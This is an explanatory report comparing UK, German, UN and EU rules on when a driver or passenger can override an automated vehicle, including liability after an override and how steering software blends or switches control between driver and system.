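The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) limits the criminal liability of a "user-in-charge", who is someone in an authorised automated vehicle in a position to control it but not controlling it while its self-driving feature is on. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. They are still the driver for other purposes, so they can be liable for an unpaid toll, for example.

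The definition of a user-in-charge in the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assumes that controls are within reach, but it contains no duty like Germany's to let the person override the system at any time. The Act leaves most technical conditions to each vehicle's authorisation and to later regulations. It also allows vehicles with no user-in-charge. According to the law firm Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a licensed operator oversees these vehicles instead, including when they travel empty. So the UK has no general requirement that someone in a self-driving car be able to override it.

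If the car issues a transition demand and the user-in-charge has not taken control by the end of the transition period, they can be prosecuted for what happens next, unless the car breaches the requirements for dealing safely with a missed demand. They also lose their immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorised.

The Act is less clear about brief corrections. Someone who nudges the wheel while the feature stays on is arguably controlling the vehicle, and so is not the user-in-charge during the nudge. The authorisation determines when a feature counts as engaged, but the definition of user-in-charge separately requires that the person not be controlling the vehicle. Regulations could clarify this. The sections on the user-in-charge were not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official text of that August still marked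 them as prospective.

### A crash one second after an override

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself in slow motorway traffic while its owner watches a film in the driver's seat. The ADS fails to detect a row of cones closing the lane and issues no transition demand. The owner looks up, grabs the wheel and swerves into the next lane. One second later, the car hits a motorcyclist and breaks his leg.

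Under the UK Act, the owner was controlling the car at the moment of impact and was no longer its user-in-charge. She may still be immune under section 47(3), which covers the aftermath of something the vehicle did while she was the user-in-charge. She loses that immunity if the crash also resulted from her driving after the override and that driving fell below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Those circumstances would include having a second to react to a danger the car had created. She commits no offence if a careful driver would have swerved too, but she could face prosecution if the car had plenty of room to stop and she swerved without looking.

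The immunity does not determine who compensates the motorcyclist. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe licensed entities that assume liability for how an automated vehicle drives. The earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. If a court instead blamed the owner's swerve, her compulsory motor insurance should cover the claim. The motorcyclist would probably deal with the same insurer either way, but the insurer would have a stronger case for recovering the money from the manufacturer if the ADS was at fault.

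In Germany, the owner was the driver throughout, so the override does not change her status. Sections 1a and 1b contain no immunity like the one in section 47(3), and a criminal court would apply ordinary negligence rules. Watching the film would not by itself be a breach if she had stayed alert enough to take over. The court would ask whether the cones should have made her act sooner and whether a reasonable driver would have swerved.

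The motorcyclist's claim in Germany would be simpler. As the car's keeper, the owner is liable under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act even if she did nothing wrong. As its driver, she is also liable under section 18 unless she shows that she was not at fault. The cause could still matter in a very large claim, because section 12 raises the cap on compensation for death and injury from €5 million to €10 million when the use of an automated function caused the damage. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, also considers product liability and general tort law, under which the manufacturer could also be liable.

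Small changes to the facts would affect the owner's criminal responsibility differently in the two countries.

| What the owner does | Germany | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves as a careful driver would | Probably not negligent | Immune |
| Swerves carelessly | May be negligent | Not immune |
| Does nothing, and the car issues no demand | May be negligent if the need to take over was obvious | Immune |
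| Ignores a demand until time runs out | Probably negligent | Not immune, unless the car fails to cope as required |

The countries differ most when the owner does nothing and the car has not asked for help. German law can penalise her for failing to override, while the UK Act protects her. In the UK, she takes a greater legal risk by intervening badly than by leaving the car alone. That may discourage reckless grabs at the wheel, but it may also make her hesitate when an override would prevent a crash.

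Both systems depend on knowing exactly when control passed between the car and the driver. A defendant in the UK who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time. In Germany, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires the car to store the time and position of each change of control and each request to take over. Such a record would show that the owner was steering when the car hit the motorcyclist, but a court would also need camera footage, witnesses or other data from the car to determine whether she could have stopped before the cones.

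## What override do vehicle approval rules require today?

Because the Vienna Convention accepts any system that meets the international vehicle rules, those rules largely determine what a car must do when a person tries to overrule it. If a person is driving or waiting to take over, the rules require the car to yield to that person's steering and braking, with some exceptions. For cars that need no driver, EU rules give passengers a way to ask the car to stop but forbid switching to manual driving while it is moving. The new UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) cover both kinds of vehicle and leave more to the manufacturer.

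### Steering against a driver assistance system

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, has the simplest override requirement. Under paragraph 5.1.6, the driver must be able to override an assistance system's steering at any time by a deliberate action. For lane-keeping systems, paragraph 5.6.2.1.3 limits the steering-wheel effort needed to override to 50 newtons, roughly the force it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag.

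Paragraph 5.6.4.3 sets the same limit for systems that change lanes. It also allows the system to stay active while the driver steers, as long as the driver's input has priority. A system can therefore comply even if the override lasts only as long as the driver is steering. A driver who steers away from a lorry and then lets go of the wheel may find the system steering again.

The 50-newton limit is a maximum, and there is no minimum. One manufacturer's system can yield to a light touch while another's resists until the driver pulls quite hard, so even with a common rule, some of the variation that troubles people in unfamiliar cars remains. But a test engineer can measure the force and fail a car that exceeds the limit, whereas most of the newer requirements can't be tested this way.

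The limit cannot apply to a car without a steering wheel. In January 2026, associations of carmakers and suppliers proposed amending Regulation No. 79 so that authorities could approve ADS vehicles with no manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems that control steering and speed together. It also requires that the driver be able to override the system or switch it off. Its provisions come in three strengths, which the introduction to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, explains:

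- "The system shall" introduces a firm requirement.
- "The system shall aim to" covers things that a system may not always manage, for example because of an outside disturbance.
- "The system shall be designed to" covers things that an assessor can check more easily by examining the design than by measuring what the car does.

Anyone drafting a universal override rule would have to choose among these wordings. If the rule requires that a car "shall" yield to the brake pedal, a track test determines whether the car passes. If the car only has to be designed to yield, approval depends on how an assessor interprets the manufacturer's control strategy.

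The override in a Level 2 car is also becoming more important. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, endorsed rules that let Level 2 systems start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

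If an inattentive driver does nothing, a system that needs confirmation won't start the manoeuvre, but one that doesn't need it will. The driver can still override the system, but must notice a bad decision and cancel it after the car has begun to move. ETSC considers the technology risky. Since the legal right to override is unchanged, any added danger comes from how much the driver must notice and how soon.

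### Overriding a Level 3 car

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation calls the fallback user "the driver".

Under paragraph 6.3.1, steering overrides the system only when it exceeds a "reasonable threshold" that prevents accidental overrides, such as when a person watching a film knocks the wheel with a knee. The threshold must specify both a force and a duration, and it must vary with several factors, including whether the driver is attentive. Under paragraph 6.3.1.1, drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or if their head movements show that they are attending to the driving.

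Pedals work differently from the wheel, because a car that switched off whenever someone braked might have nobody steering it.

| What the driver does | What the car does | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the wheel and steers beyond the threshold | Yields and switches the system off | 6.3.1, 6.2.5.1 |
| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the system | Yields and switches the system off | 6.3.2, 6.2.5.1 |
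| Brakes harder than the system with no hands on the wheel | Slows as the driver wants, keeps steering and issues a transition demand | 6.3.2, 6.3.4 |
| Presses the accelerator with no hands on the wheel | May speed up, within the regulation's limits, and issues a transition demand if the press exceeds a threshold | 6.3.3, 6.3.4 |
| Uses the off switch | Switches the system off, after ensuring that the driver is in control of the steering | 6.2.4 |

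After a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over, the system keeps driving and normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car by itself. A driver who only stamps on the brake therefore slows the car immediately, and the system then asks them to take over the rest of the driving.

The regulation makes an important exception in paragraph 6.3.5, which lets the system reduce or suppress the effect of any driver input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. Paragraph 6.2.5.3 also lets the system delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, the manufacturer may use a different override strategy, which it must declare and have assessed.

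This exception could have changed the outcome of the motorway crash described above, in which the owner swerved to avoid a row of cones and hit a motorcyclist. If the ADS had detected the motorcyclist, Regulation No. 157 would have allowed it to resist her swerve. But the same ADS had failed to detect the cones, so it might have kept the car in the closed lane. Suppressing an override helps when the system has detected the car's surroundings more accurately than the driver has, but does harm when the driver has seen something the system missed.

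The exception is also hard to reconcile with Germany's "at any time" requirement. But German law requires compliance with the international rules too, so a court would probably read the two requirements together. Under that reading, a system would comply with both if it suppressed an input for a moment to avoid a collision, but not if it regularly resisted the driver.

Regulation No. 157 requires an override but doesn't specify how much steering force triggers it, or for how long the driver must apply that force. The manufacturer chooses both and justifies them to the technical service, the body that tests vehicles for the approval authority. This flexibility has a purpose, since the right threshold may depend on the steering system and on how well the car's cameras can see the driver. But two cars approved under the same paragraph could respond differently to the same pull on the wheel,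 so a driver used to one may find the other's override unfamiliar.

After the driver takes over, the car must not automatically switch to a system that continuously steers or controls its speed (paragraph 6.2.6). A driver who has just taken over should not have to guess whether the car is still helping to steer. The car may still provide corrective steering that fades as the driver gets used to driving again, and safety systems such as automatic emergency braking stay on.

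### The new UN rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 185 allows approval of far more vehicles than Regulation No. 157 does. It covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light four-wheelers, and it isn't limited to lane keeping on motorways. Its counterpart under the 1998 Agreement, global technical regulation (GTR) No. 26, contains largely the same technical requirements.

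*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, dates the adoption of the GTR to 24 June 2026. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted Regulation No. 185 at the same session. As of early December 2026, that regulation is not in force, so no authority can approve a car under it. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than one-fifth of them object by late January 2027. Otherwise, it will be adopted under the Agreement and enter into force on the same date. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* had reported that the rules would probably take effect within a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

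The two regulations rely less on fixed tests than the older ones do. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer would therefore have to argue that its way of handing over control is safe, and an assessor would have to judge that argument.

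The regulations divide ADS features into those that depend on a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that do not (ADSF-2). According to Autocrypt, an ADSF-1 feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If that person is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulations' term for a safe, controlled state.

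The distinction is between features, not vehicles. A car with a steering wheel may have an ADSF-2 feature and carry someone in the driver's seat who has no duty to drive. SAE International made this point in a proposal for the official guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). SAE also wanted the guidance to say that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe and legal place after leaving their operational design domain, because it thought having a fallback user did not justify a different standard.

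### Checking that the person is ready

Under J3016, a Level 3 system must give up control immediately when a person takes over without being prompted. Regulation No. 185 puts more weight on whether the person is fit to drive at that moment.

The draft of paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1(b), which concerns where the person is looking, referred to a gaze directed at "a driving task relevant area". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group accepted a proposal from the European Transport Safety Council, the Netherlands, the UK and Canada to change "a" to "the". The same change went into paragraph 4.2.2.3.8.1(b) of the GTR.

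The change of one word affects how much the person must have seen. On the old wording, a manufacturer could argue that a glance at any one relevant place was enough. The proposal came with guidance that treats "the" area as a set of zones:

- the windscreen
- the left and right windows
- the inside mirror and the two outside mirrors
- the instrument display

Under the guidance, a person may need to have checked only one of these zones or several, depending on the feature and the traffic. This is sensible, because a driver taking over in a queue may need only to look ahead, while one about to change lanes should also check a mirror. But it means one car could release control after a glance that would not be enough in another.

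The zones are in an unfinished guidance document, which is meant to explain the regulations without adding obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), GRVA sent it to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 could therefore be in force for weeks before its gaze check has an agreed explanation.

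The gaze check supplements more basic ones. Paragraph 4.2.2.1.6 of the draft GTR required the car to assess continuously whether the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the principle but complained that the draft defined neither term. It took "correctly seated" to mean neither reclined nor too far from the controls. It also warned that driver monitoring works less well in some lighting and with some eyewear, and that several US states restrict or may restrict collecting biometric data such as gaze.

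Eyewear that hides a user's eyes from the cameras inside the car would complicate an override. Suppose a fallback user in sunglasses looks up and sees a van reversing out of a driveway. The ADS has not reacted, and the cameras can't detect where she is looking. If the ADS had to confirm her gaze before it accepted any command, it would reject hers even though she was alert and right about the danger. But without any check, a man who woke with a start and grabbed the wheel could steer the car into the next lane.

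A readiness check is easier to justify when the ADS has asked for the handover, since it can usually keep driving until the person is ready. When a person intervenes without being asked, they may have noticed something the ADS has not, and a delay could make the intervention too late to help. Regulation No. 157 makes the steering threshold depend on attentiveness, so a firm enough pull on the wheel can still override the system. A manufacturer could use a similar design under Regulation No. 185 and defend it in the safety case.

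GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group that drafted the rules listed "ADS deactivation" among the provisions that needed amendment or improvement. The list of future work is dated May 2026, a month before the forum adopted the regulations. It also includes the transition from an ADS to a driver assistance system, which Regulation No. 157 does not allow to happen automatically.

The person also has to know whether they or the car is driving. According to an explanation of paragraph 6.2.2.1.4 in the working papers, the car continuously gives the user enough information to be able to take over. It could do this with ambient lighting, warning lights or a change in the colour of the dashboard. The regulation does not appear to prescribe a common signal, so different makers could use different colours.

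### May the car disable its steering wheel?

If a car disables its wheel and pedals while the ADS drives, a person in the driver's seat can't override it by steering or braking. Inside Global Tech reported that the UN draft treated disabling the manual controls as a safeguard against misuse. For example, a child in the front seat of a moving robotaxi couldn't steer it by turning the wheel.

The experts had debated this for some time. GlobalAutoRegs lists a working paper on "suppression of controls" and another on the "state of vehicle controls".

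The better reading is that manufacturers may disable the controls but do not always have to. If a feature relies on a fallback user, the wheel and pedals must work by the time that person takes over, so disabling them for the whole trip would defeat the purpose of having one. Without a fallback user, there is less reason to keep the controls working and more reason to protect them from passengers.

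A universal override rule would conflict with approval rules that allow manufacturers to disable the controls, even if those rules don't require it. If the person in the driver's seat had to be able to override every car, manufacturers could no longer use this safeguard. They could keep it if the rule required only a way to stop the car, because a passenger could press a stop button while the steering wheel stayed inactive.

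Police officers may similarly need the car to do something that the ADS can't. The UK proposed guidance under which the ADS must have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents", such as an order to pull over, give way or avoid a road. An ADSF-1 feature could respond by transferring control to the fallback user. The manufacturer could also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would confirm that deactivating the ADS for this purpose is appropriate.

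These are options, so an officer could not count on any particular one being available. A manufacturer that disables a car's controls needs a way to restore them for an officer who is allowed to drive it. The working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions of the regulations did not address. The guidance can mention remote intervention as a way to comply, but the regulations do not yet have developed requirements for the people who provide it.

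### Driverless vehicles in the EU

EU law is more explicit about what people may not do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of "fully automated vehicles", which drive without supervision. It applies to vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. The consolidated text of 24 March 2026 changes the rules on valet parking but keeps the 2022 restrictions on human drivers.

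The main restriction concerns dual-mode vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can be driven either by a person or by the ADS. Under Article 2(34), the vehicle may change between the two modes only at a standstill, so a person in the driver's seat who wants to take over must first get the car to stop. The EU therefore does not allow these vehicles to offer the immediate takeover that Regulation No. 157 requires of a Level 3 car.

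Germany's "at any time" rule would conflict with this if it applied to a dual-mode vehicle driving without supervision. But such a vehicle would more naturally fall under Germany's 2021 rules for cars that need no driver. Their deactivation requirement is compatible with the vehicle stopping before anyone drives.

Some driverless vehicles have an "on-board operator", such as an attendant on a shuttle bus. Article 2(24) lists what this person may do:

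- activate, restart or deactivate the ADS
- ask the ADS to stop the vehicle through a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary
- ask the ADS to move the stopped vehicle somewhere better at no more than 6 km/h after such a manoeuvre
- change the itinerary or the stops
- help passengers

The on-board operator may not drive, and the ADS must continue to perform the driving task in all of these situations. Article 2(25) gives a remote intervention operator the same powers, where it is safe to use them, and the same ban on driving. The permission to deactivate the ADS seems to conflict with the ADS's duty to keep driving. The two rules make most sense together if the operator can end automated driving once the vehicle has stopped, or start a process that leads to a stop.

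Passengers have a weaker but more general right. Paragraph 6.3 of Annex II requires every approved vehicle to give its occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must have a way out once the vehicle is stationary. If the vehicle relies on a remote operator, paragraph 6.2 also requires an audiovisual link so that occupants can call the operator.

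A vehicle may keep moving for a while after a passenger asks it to stop. Under paragraph 5.1, the ADS must choose the safest possible place to stop, taking account of traffic and the road, and aim to slow down at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a vehicle going 50 km/h would need about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop, and it might first drive on to find a suitable place. In the flooded street described earlier, it could stop too late. If the passenger asked early enough and the vehicle was dual-mode, someone with a licence could then switch to manual driving and reverse out.

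The regulation allows some manual driving in vehicles that are not dual-mode. Under paragraph 10.1 of Annex II, a person may drive such a vehicle at up to 6 km/h for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre. Except in case of failure, the ADS must keep scanning for obstacles and help the person stop before hitting one. The person may stand outside and use a remote control, as long as they can see the vehicle and are within 10 metres of it. If the manufacturer wants people to drive the vehicle faster than 6 km/h, it counts as dual-mode under paragraph 10.3. These rules let a technician move a broken-down shuttle off a junction without giving passengers a way to take over in traffic.

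The ADS must also record the time of each activation, deactivation and input from a remote intervention operator, accurate to within one second. That would be too imprecise to establish whether the override came before the impact in the motorway crash described above, where they were a second apart. The imprecision matters less for vehicles that can change mode only when stationary.

### Testing an override in a car park

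Automated valet parking is a partial exception to the EU's approach, because the approval tests include an override while the car is moving. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and the car finds a space by itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets detailed requirements for these systems and limits them to 30 km/h. It is also a step towards approving them in unlimited numbers, whereas the EU still limits other driverless vehicles to small series of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

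Annex V, which the 2026 regulation added to the 2022 one, contains two override tests. In the first, under paragraph 8.2.2.1, someone outside the moving car performs an override action. In the second step of this test, the car leaves the minimal risk condition, so the action evidently has to make it stop first. An attendant who saw an empty car heading for a child could use this kind of override.

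In the second test, under paragraph 8.2.2.2, someone inside the moving car uses the driving controls. The paragraph describes this as a test of override or deactivation, but the driving task then continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". The car might brake and wait, or respond to the input and then carry on. The regulation does not require the car to hand over the driving immediately. Doing so would conflict with the rule that dual-mode vehicles change mode only at a standstill.

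The tests can also vary between systems and between authorities. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that are relevant to its system, and the second test would have little relevance to a car that may not carry anyone while it parks itself. The approval authority sets the pass criteria, based on the regulation's requirements, and can ask for further scenarios. Since there is no fixed force, delay or stopping distance, two authorities could accept different responses to the same press of the brake.

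These gaps are tolerable in a car park, where the car moves slowly and must avoid hitting anything that is in its path or crosses it. They would matter more on a public road. But the test from outside the car is a useful model for a broader rule, because it lets an authority check that a person who is not in the driver's seat can command the car.

A dual-mode car with valet parking must also meet Regulation No. 79 on steering (04 series of amendments or later). When the parking system switches off, it must return the controls to the driver with no continuous assistance active. Except in an emergency, the system may be switched on or off only in a parking space or at a designated handover point.

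### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act resembles a general override rule. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard or override a system's output and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Under Article 2(2) of the Act, only a handful of provisions apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's two main vehicle approval laws, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. Article 14 is not among those provisions. Legislators limited the Act this way because vehicles already had a detailed approval system, and a second one could have imposed conflicting requirements on the same car.

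Article 14 can still influence vehicle rules indirectly. Article 109 of the Act amends Regulation 2019/2144 so that the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it writes certain technical rules for vehicles. Article 11(2) of Regulation 2019/2144, the power this amendment concerns, is the legal basis for both the 2022 and 2026 regulations on driverless vehicles.

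Taking a requirement "into account" is weaker than applying it. The Commission could decide that a passenger's stop request is enough oversight for a driverless shuttle, or it could require more. The recitals of the 2026 regulation, which explain the reasons for it, do not mention the AI Act. A passenger could not rely on Article 14 to get a steering wheel in a robotaxi, and even if the article applied directly, it might require only a stop button.

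### The rules compared

The table separates the two kinds of ADS feature because Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 give the people in the car different roles for each.

| Rule | Vehicle | Override required | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 79 | Cars with assisted steering | Driver can override the steering with no more than 50 N | System may resume after a correction |
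| UN Regulation No. 171 | Level 2 cars | Driver can override the system or switch it off | System may stay active after a correction |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Level 3 cars on motorways and similar roads | Car yields to steering above a threshold and to harder braking | System may suppress an input that risks an imminent collision, and may delay switching off in an emergency |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) and GTR No. 26, with a fallback user | ADS vehicles | Car transfers control to a fallback user who is ready | Car stops safely if the user is unavailable or does not respond |
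| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) and GTR No. 26, without a fallback user | ADS vehicles, including those with no manual controls | No takeover by a fallback user | Manufacturer may disable any manual controls while the ADS drives |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless and dual-mode vehicles | Occupants can ask the vehicle to stop | No change to manual driving while moving; operators may not drive |
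| EU Regulation 2026/481 | Cars with automated valet parking | Tests of override from outside and inside the car | Manufacturer selects the relevant tests and decides how the car continues after an input from inside |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People can override or stop the system, where appropriate | Does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles |

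## How does a car choose between the driver's command and its own?

Approval rules often require a car to yield to its driver, but the car's computers detect only a turn of the steering column, the movement of a pedal or a signal from a button. The software must then determine whether the driver meant to intervene, how much of the driving to hand over and how to show who is driving afterwards.

### Reading the driver's hands and feet

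A steering override usually starts with a sensor that measures torque, or twisting force, in the steering column. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review of research, describes the wheel as a direct two-way interface through which the system measures the driver's torque and the driver feels the system's. But the tyres also twist the column, as does the inertia of the wheel and of the driver's arms. The software has to allow for these effects before it can distinguish the driver's steering from a jolt caused by a pothole.

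A brake pedal sensor measures how far or how hard the driver presses, and the software converts this into a requested deceleration. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 motorway systems, the driver's braking overrides the system's when it is harder. If the car is already slowing at 3 metres per second squared and the driver asks for 2, the car keeps slowing at 3. This is sensible, but the pedal may seem unresponsive to the driver.

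Because buttons are easy to press by accident, the same regulation requires a safeguard such as a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. A frightened person could get any of these wrong, as with the Lexus button that had to be held for up to three seconds. The regulation also treats switching on the indicator firmly enough as a sign of intent, which triggers a transition demand but not an immediate override.

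### How hard is a deliberate push?

By law, a driver must be able to override steering assistance with a force of no more than 50 newtons (N). Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre of the wheel, so 50 N at the rim of a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres produces 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton metres (N·m).

Researchers have worked with much smaller torques. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used a very sensitive override in a driving simulator. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) measured the torque people applied while taking over in two tasks. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) limited the system's steering motor so that a simulated driver could overpower it. The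 table also gives a rough estimate for a sleeping driver, assuming one kilogram of arm weight hangs from the side of the steering wheel.

| What the torque represents | Torque | Force at a 0.19 m rim |
|---|---|---|
| Override threshold in George and colleagues' simulator | 0.2 N·m | 1 N |
| Average driver torque in the two takeover tasks | 0.33 and 0.9 N·m | 2 N and 5 N |
| Sleeping driver's hand (estimate) | 1.9 N·m | 10 N |
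| Cap on the system's motor in the 2022 simulation | 5 N·m | 26 N |
| Legal maximum for overriding steering assistance | 9.5 N·m | 50 N |

On these figures, a sleeping driver's hand turns the wheel harder than the average driver did in either takeover task. Averages don't show peak force, and a driver who swerves will pull much harder. But a threshold low enough to detect gentle corrections will also let a sleeping driver's hand switch the system off.

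A knee, by contrast, hits the wheel hard but briefly. At 40 N it produces 7.6 N·m of torque, which is more than most designers would want to require of a driver. They can instead screen out the knee by requiring the torque to last, say, a fifth of a second. This doesn't screen out a sleeping driver's hand, which may hang on the wheel for minutes.

Both precautions delay an alarmed driver. If she increases her pull at 20 N·m per second, she reaches a threshold of 3 N·m after 0.15 seconds and one of 9.5 N·m after 0.48 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 12 metres further before she reaches the higher threshold, and another 7 during the required fifth of a second.

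Tesla owners have described what happens when the threshold is too low. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), several said they had accidentally switched off the driver assistance. The car required them to nudge the wheel to prove they were paying attention, but it also treated a nudge as an override. One driver said it was possible to "nudge it a little too much" in a bend and lose the steering assistance there. These recollections don't show how often this happens, but they do show why one signal should not serve two purposes, especially when a camera could check attention instead.

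The Level 3 rules already make the threshold depend on the driver's attentiveness. *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020) describes a system that went further. When its driver monitor indicated distraction or tiredness, the system applied its maximum assistance and prevented the driver from changing lanes. Assistance fell to a quarter of the maximum when the monitor indicated that the driver was alert, and the driver could then change lanes easily. If the monitor mistook an alert driver for a distracted or tired one, the system would prevent that driver from changing lanes.

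### Switching and blending

Once the software accepts the driver's input as deliberate, it can hand over the steering at once or mix the driver's command with its own. *Flip Co-op* (2025) draws the same distinction for machines in general, between switching, which determines who has authority at each moment, and blending, which mixes the inputs continuously.

George and colleagues compared a switching mode with a shared mode by having 24 drivers repeatedly overtake slower traffic on a simulated country road. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as though it had not detected the motorcycle. In the switching mode, drivers got full control of the steering when they applied more than 0.2 N·m of torque to the wheel. The system began to take control back once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. In the shared mode, the driver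 and the system both steered all the time, and the driver could feel the system's force on the wheel while the system measured the driver's.

Drivers reacted sooner in the shared mode than in the switching mode, used less peak force and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcycle. Some complained about the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers in the switching mode. These findings modestly support blending, but the researchers timed the driver's reaction differently in the two modes, which may account for part of the difference in reaction time. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from one university's community and knew that the system might fail. They were also supervising the car, so the result is weak evidence of how a Level 3 user who is watching a film would react.

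Drivers in the experiment also reported more control in the trials where they had reacted later, which is a reason not to judge an override by how it feels. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control.

Blending has a more basic problem, which shows up in the simplest formula for it:

u = (1−a)·u_system + a·u_driver

Here u is the command that reaches the wheels, and a is the driver's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete override). Suppose a van has stopped in the road with room to pass on either side. The car must move at least 2 metres sideways to miss it. The system steers to pass 2.5 metres to the left, and the driver steers to pass 2.5 metres to the right. If left is positive and each has half of the control, the car's sideways movement is

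u = 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 0.

The car drives straight into the van, although either command alone would have avoided it. Giving the driver most of the control may not prevent the collision. When the driver's share, a, is 0.8, the car moves 1.5 metres to the right and still hits the van. In this example, any share between 0.1 and 0.9 ends in a collision.

Blending therefore works when the driver's and the system's commands roughly agree, and designers need a way to detect when they don't. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses the same formula for steering, with shares of control that change as the car moves. Its controller multiplies the driver's steering command by the system's and adds up the products over a short recent period. If both steer the same way, the total is positive and the system gets more control. If they steer in opposite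 directions for long enough, the total turns negative and the driver's command dominates.

The words "for long enough" matter in an emergency. Suppose the period is one second, and driver and system have both been steering 2 degrees left through a bend. They then disagree about the van, and one steers 3 degrees left while the other steers 3 degrees right. Their earlier agreement keeps the total positive for the first 0.31 seconds of the conflict. At 100 km/h, the car travels more than 8 metres in that time, and the system still holds the larger share. A shorter period would reveal the conflict sooner but would also make the system react to meaningless twitches of the wheel.

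A faulty system can also distort the measurements that determine how much control it gets. Uzun and Yildiz (2026) studied this in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, using a simulated F-16 fighter whose computer helps the pilot hold the nose at the right angle. Such a computer can adjust its help to the pilot's workload, which the researchers calculate from the size of the pilot's commands and how fast they change. But bad assistance changes the aircraft's path and therefore the pilot's workload, and the computer may then classify that assistance as acceptable.

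The remedy is to run an imaginary flight alongside the real one, with a model of the pilot flying unassisted. This imaginary flight sets the acceptable range for the pilot's workload, so faulty assistance cannot shift that range. At each moment, a filter permits assistance as close as possible to what the automation proposes. It must keep the pilot's workload within the range and the real aircraft near the imaginary one. Zero assistance always meets these conditions, so the filter can cut the automation off at any time. In simulations with four kinds of severely unsafe assistance, the workload limits no longer drifted.

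The idea would suit a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to be driving anyway. It is harder to apply to Level 3, because the proof assumes a well-trained pilot who can keep the aircraft stable alone. If a Level 3 user were reading when the car cut its assistance to zero, nobody would be steering.

### When an override cancels only half the system

A driver controls speed with the feet and direction with the hands, so a car can cancel one kind of assistance and keep the other. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) allows this in Level 2 cars, and what happens afterwards depends on which control the driver used.

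| What the driver does | What the driver overrides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control | It stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control | It resumes |
| Steers | Steering assistance | It may resume, since the system may stay active |

A driver who brakes for a cyclist may switch off the speed control but leave the steering assistance on. After she releases the pedal, the wheel still moves gently under her hands, which suggests that the whole system is on. She may expect the car to slow for the queue ahead, but it will not, and only emergency braking may prevent a crash. Conversely, a driver who steers off a motorway at 110 km/h may override the steering assistance but leave the speed control running, so the car holds its speed into a tight bend.

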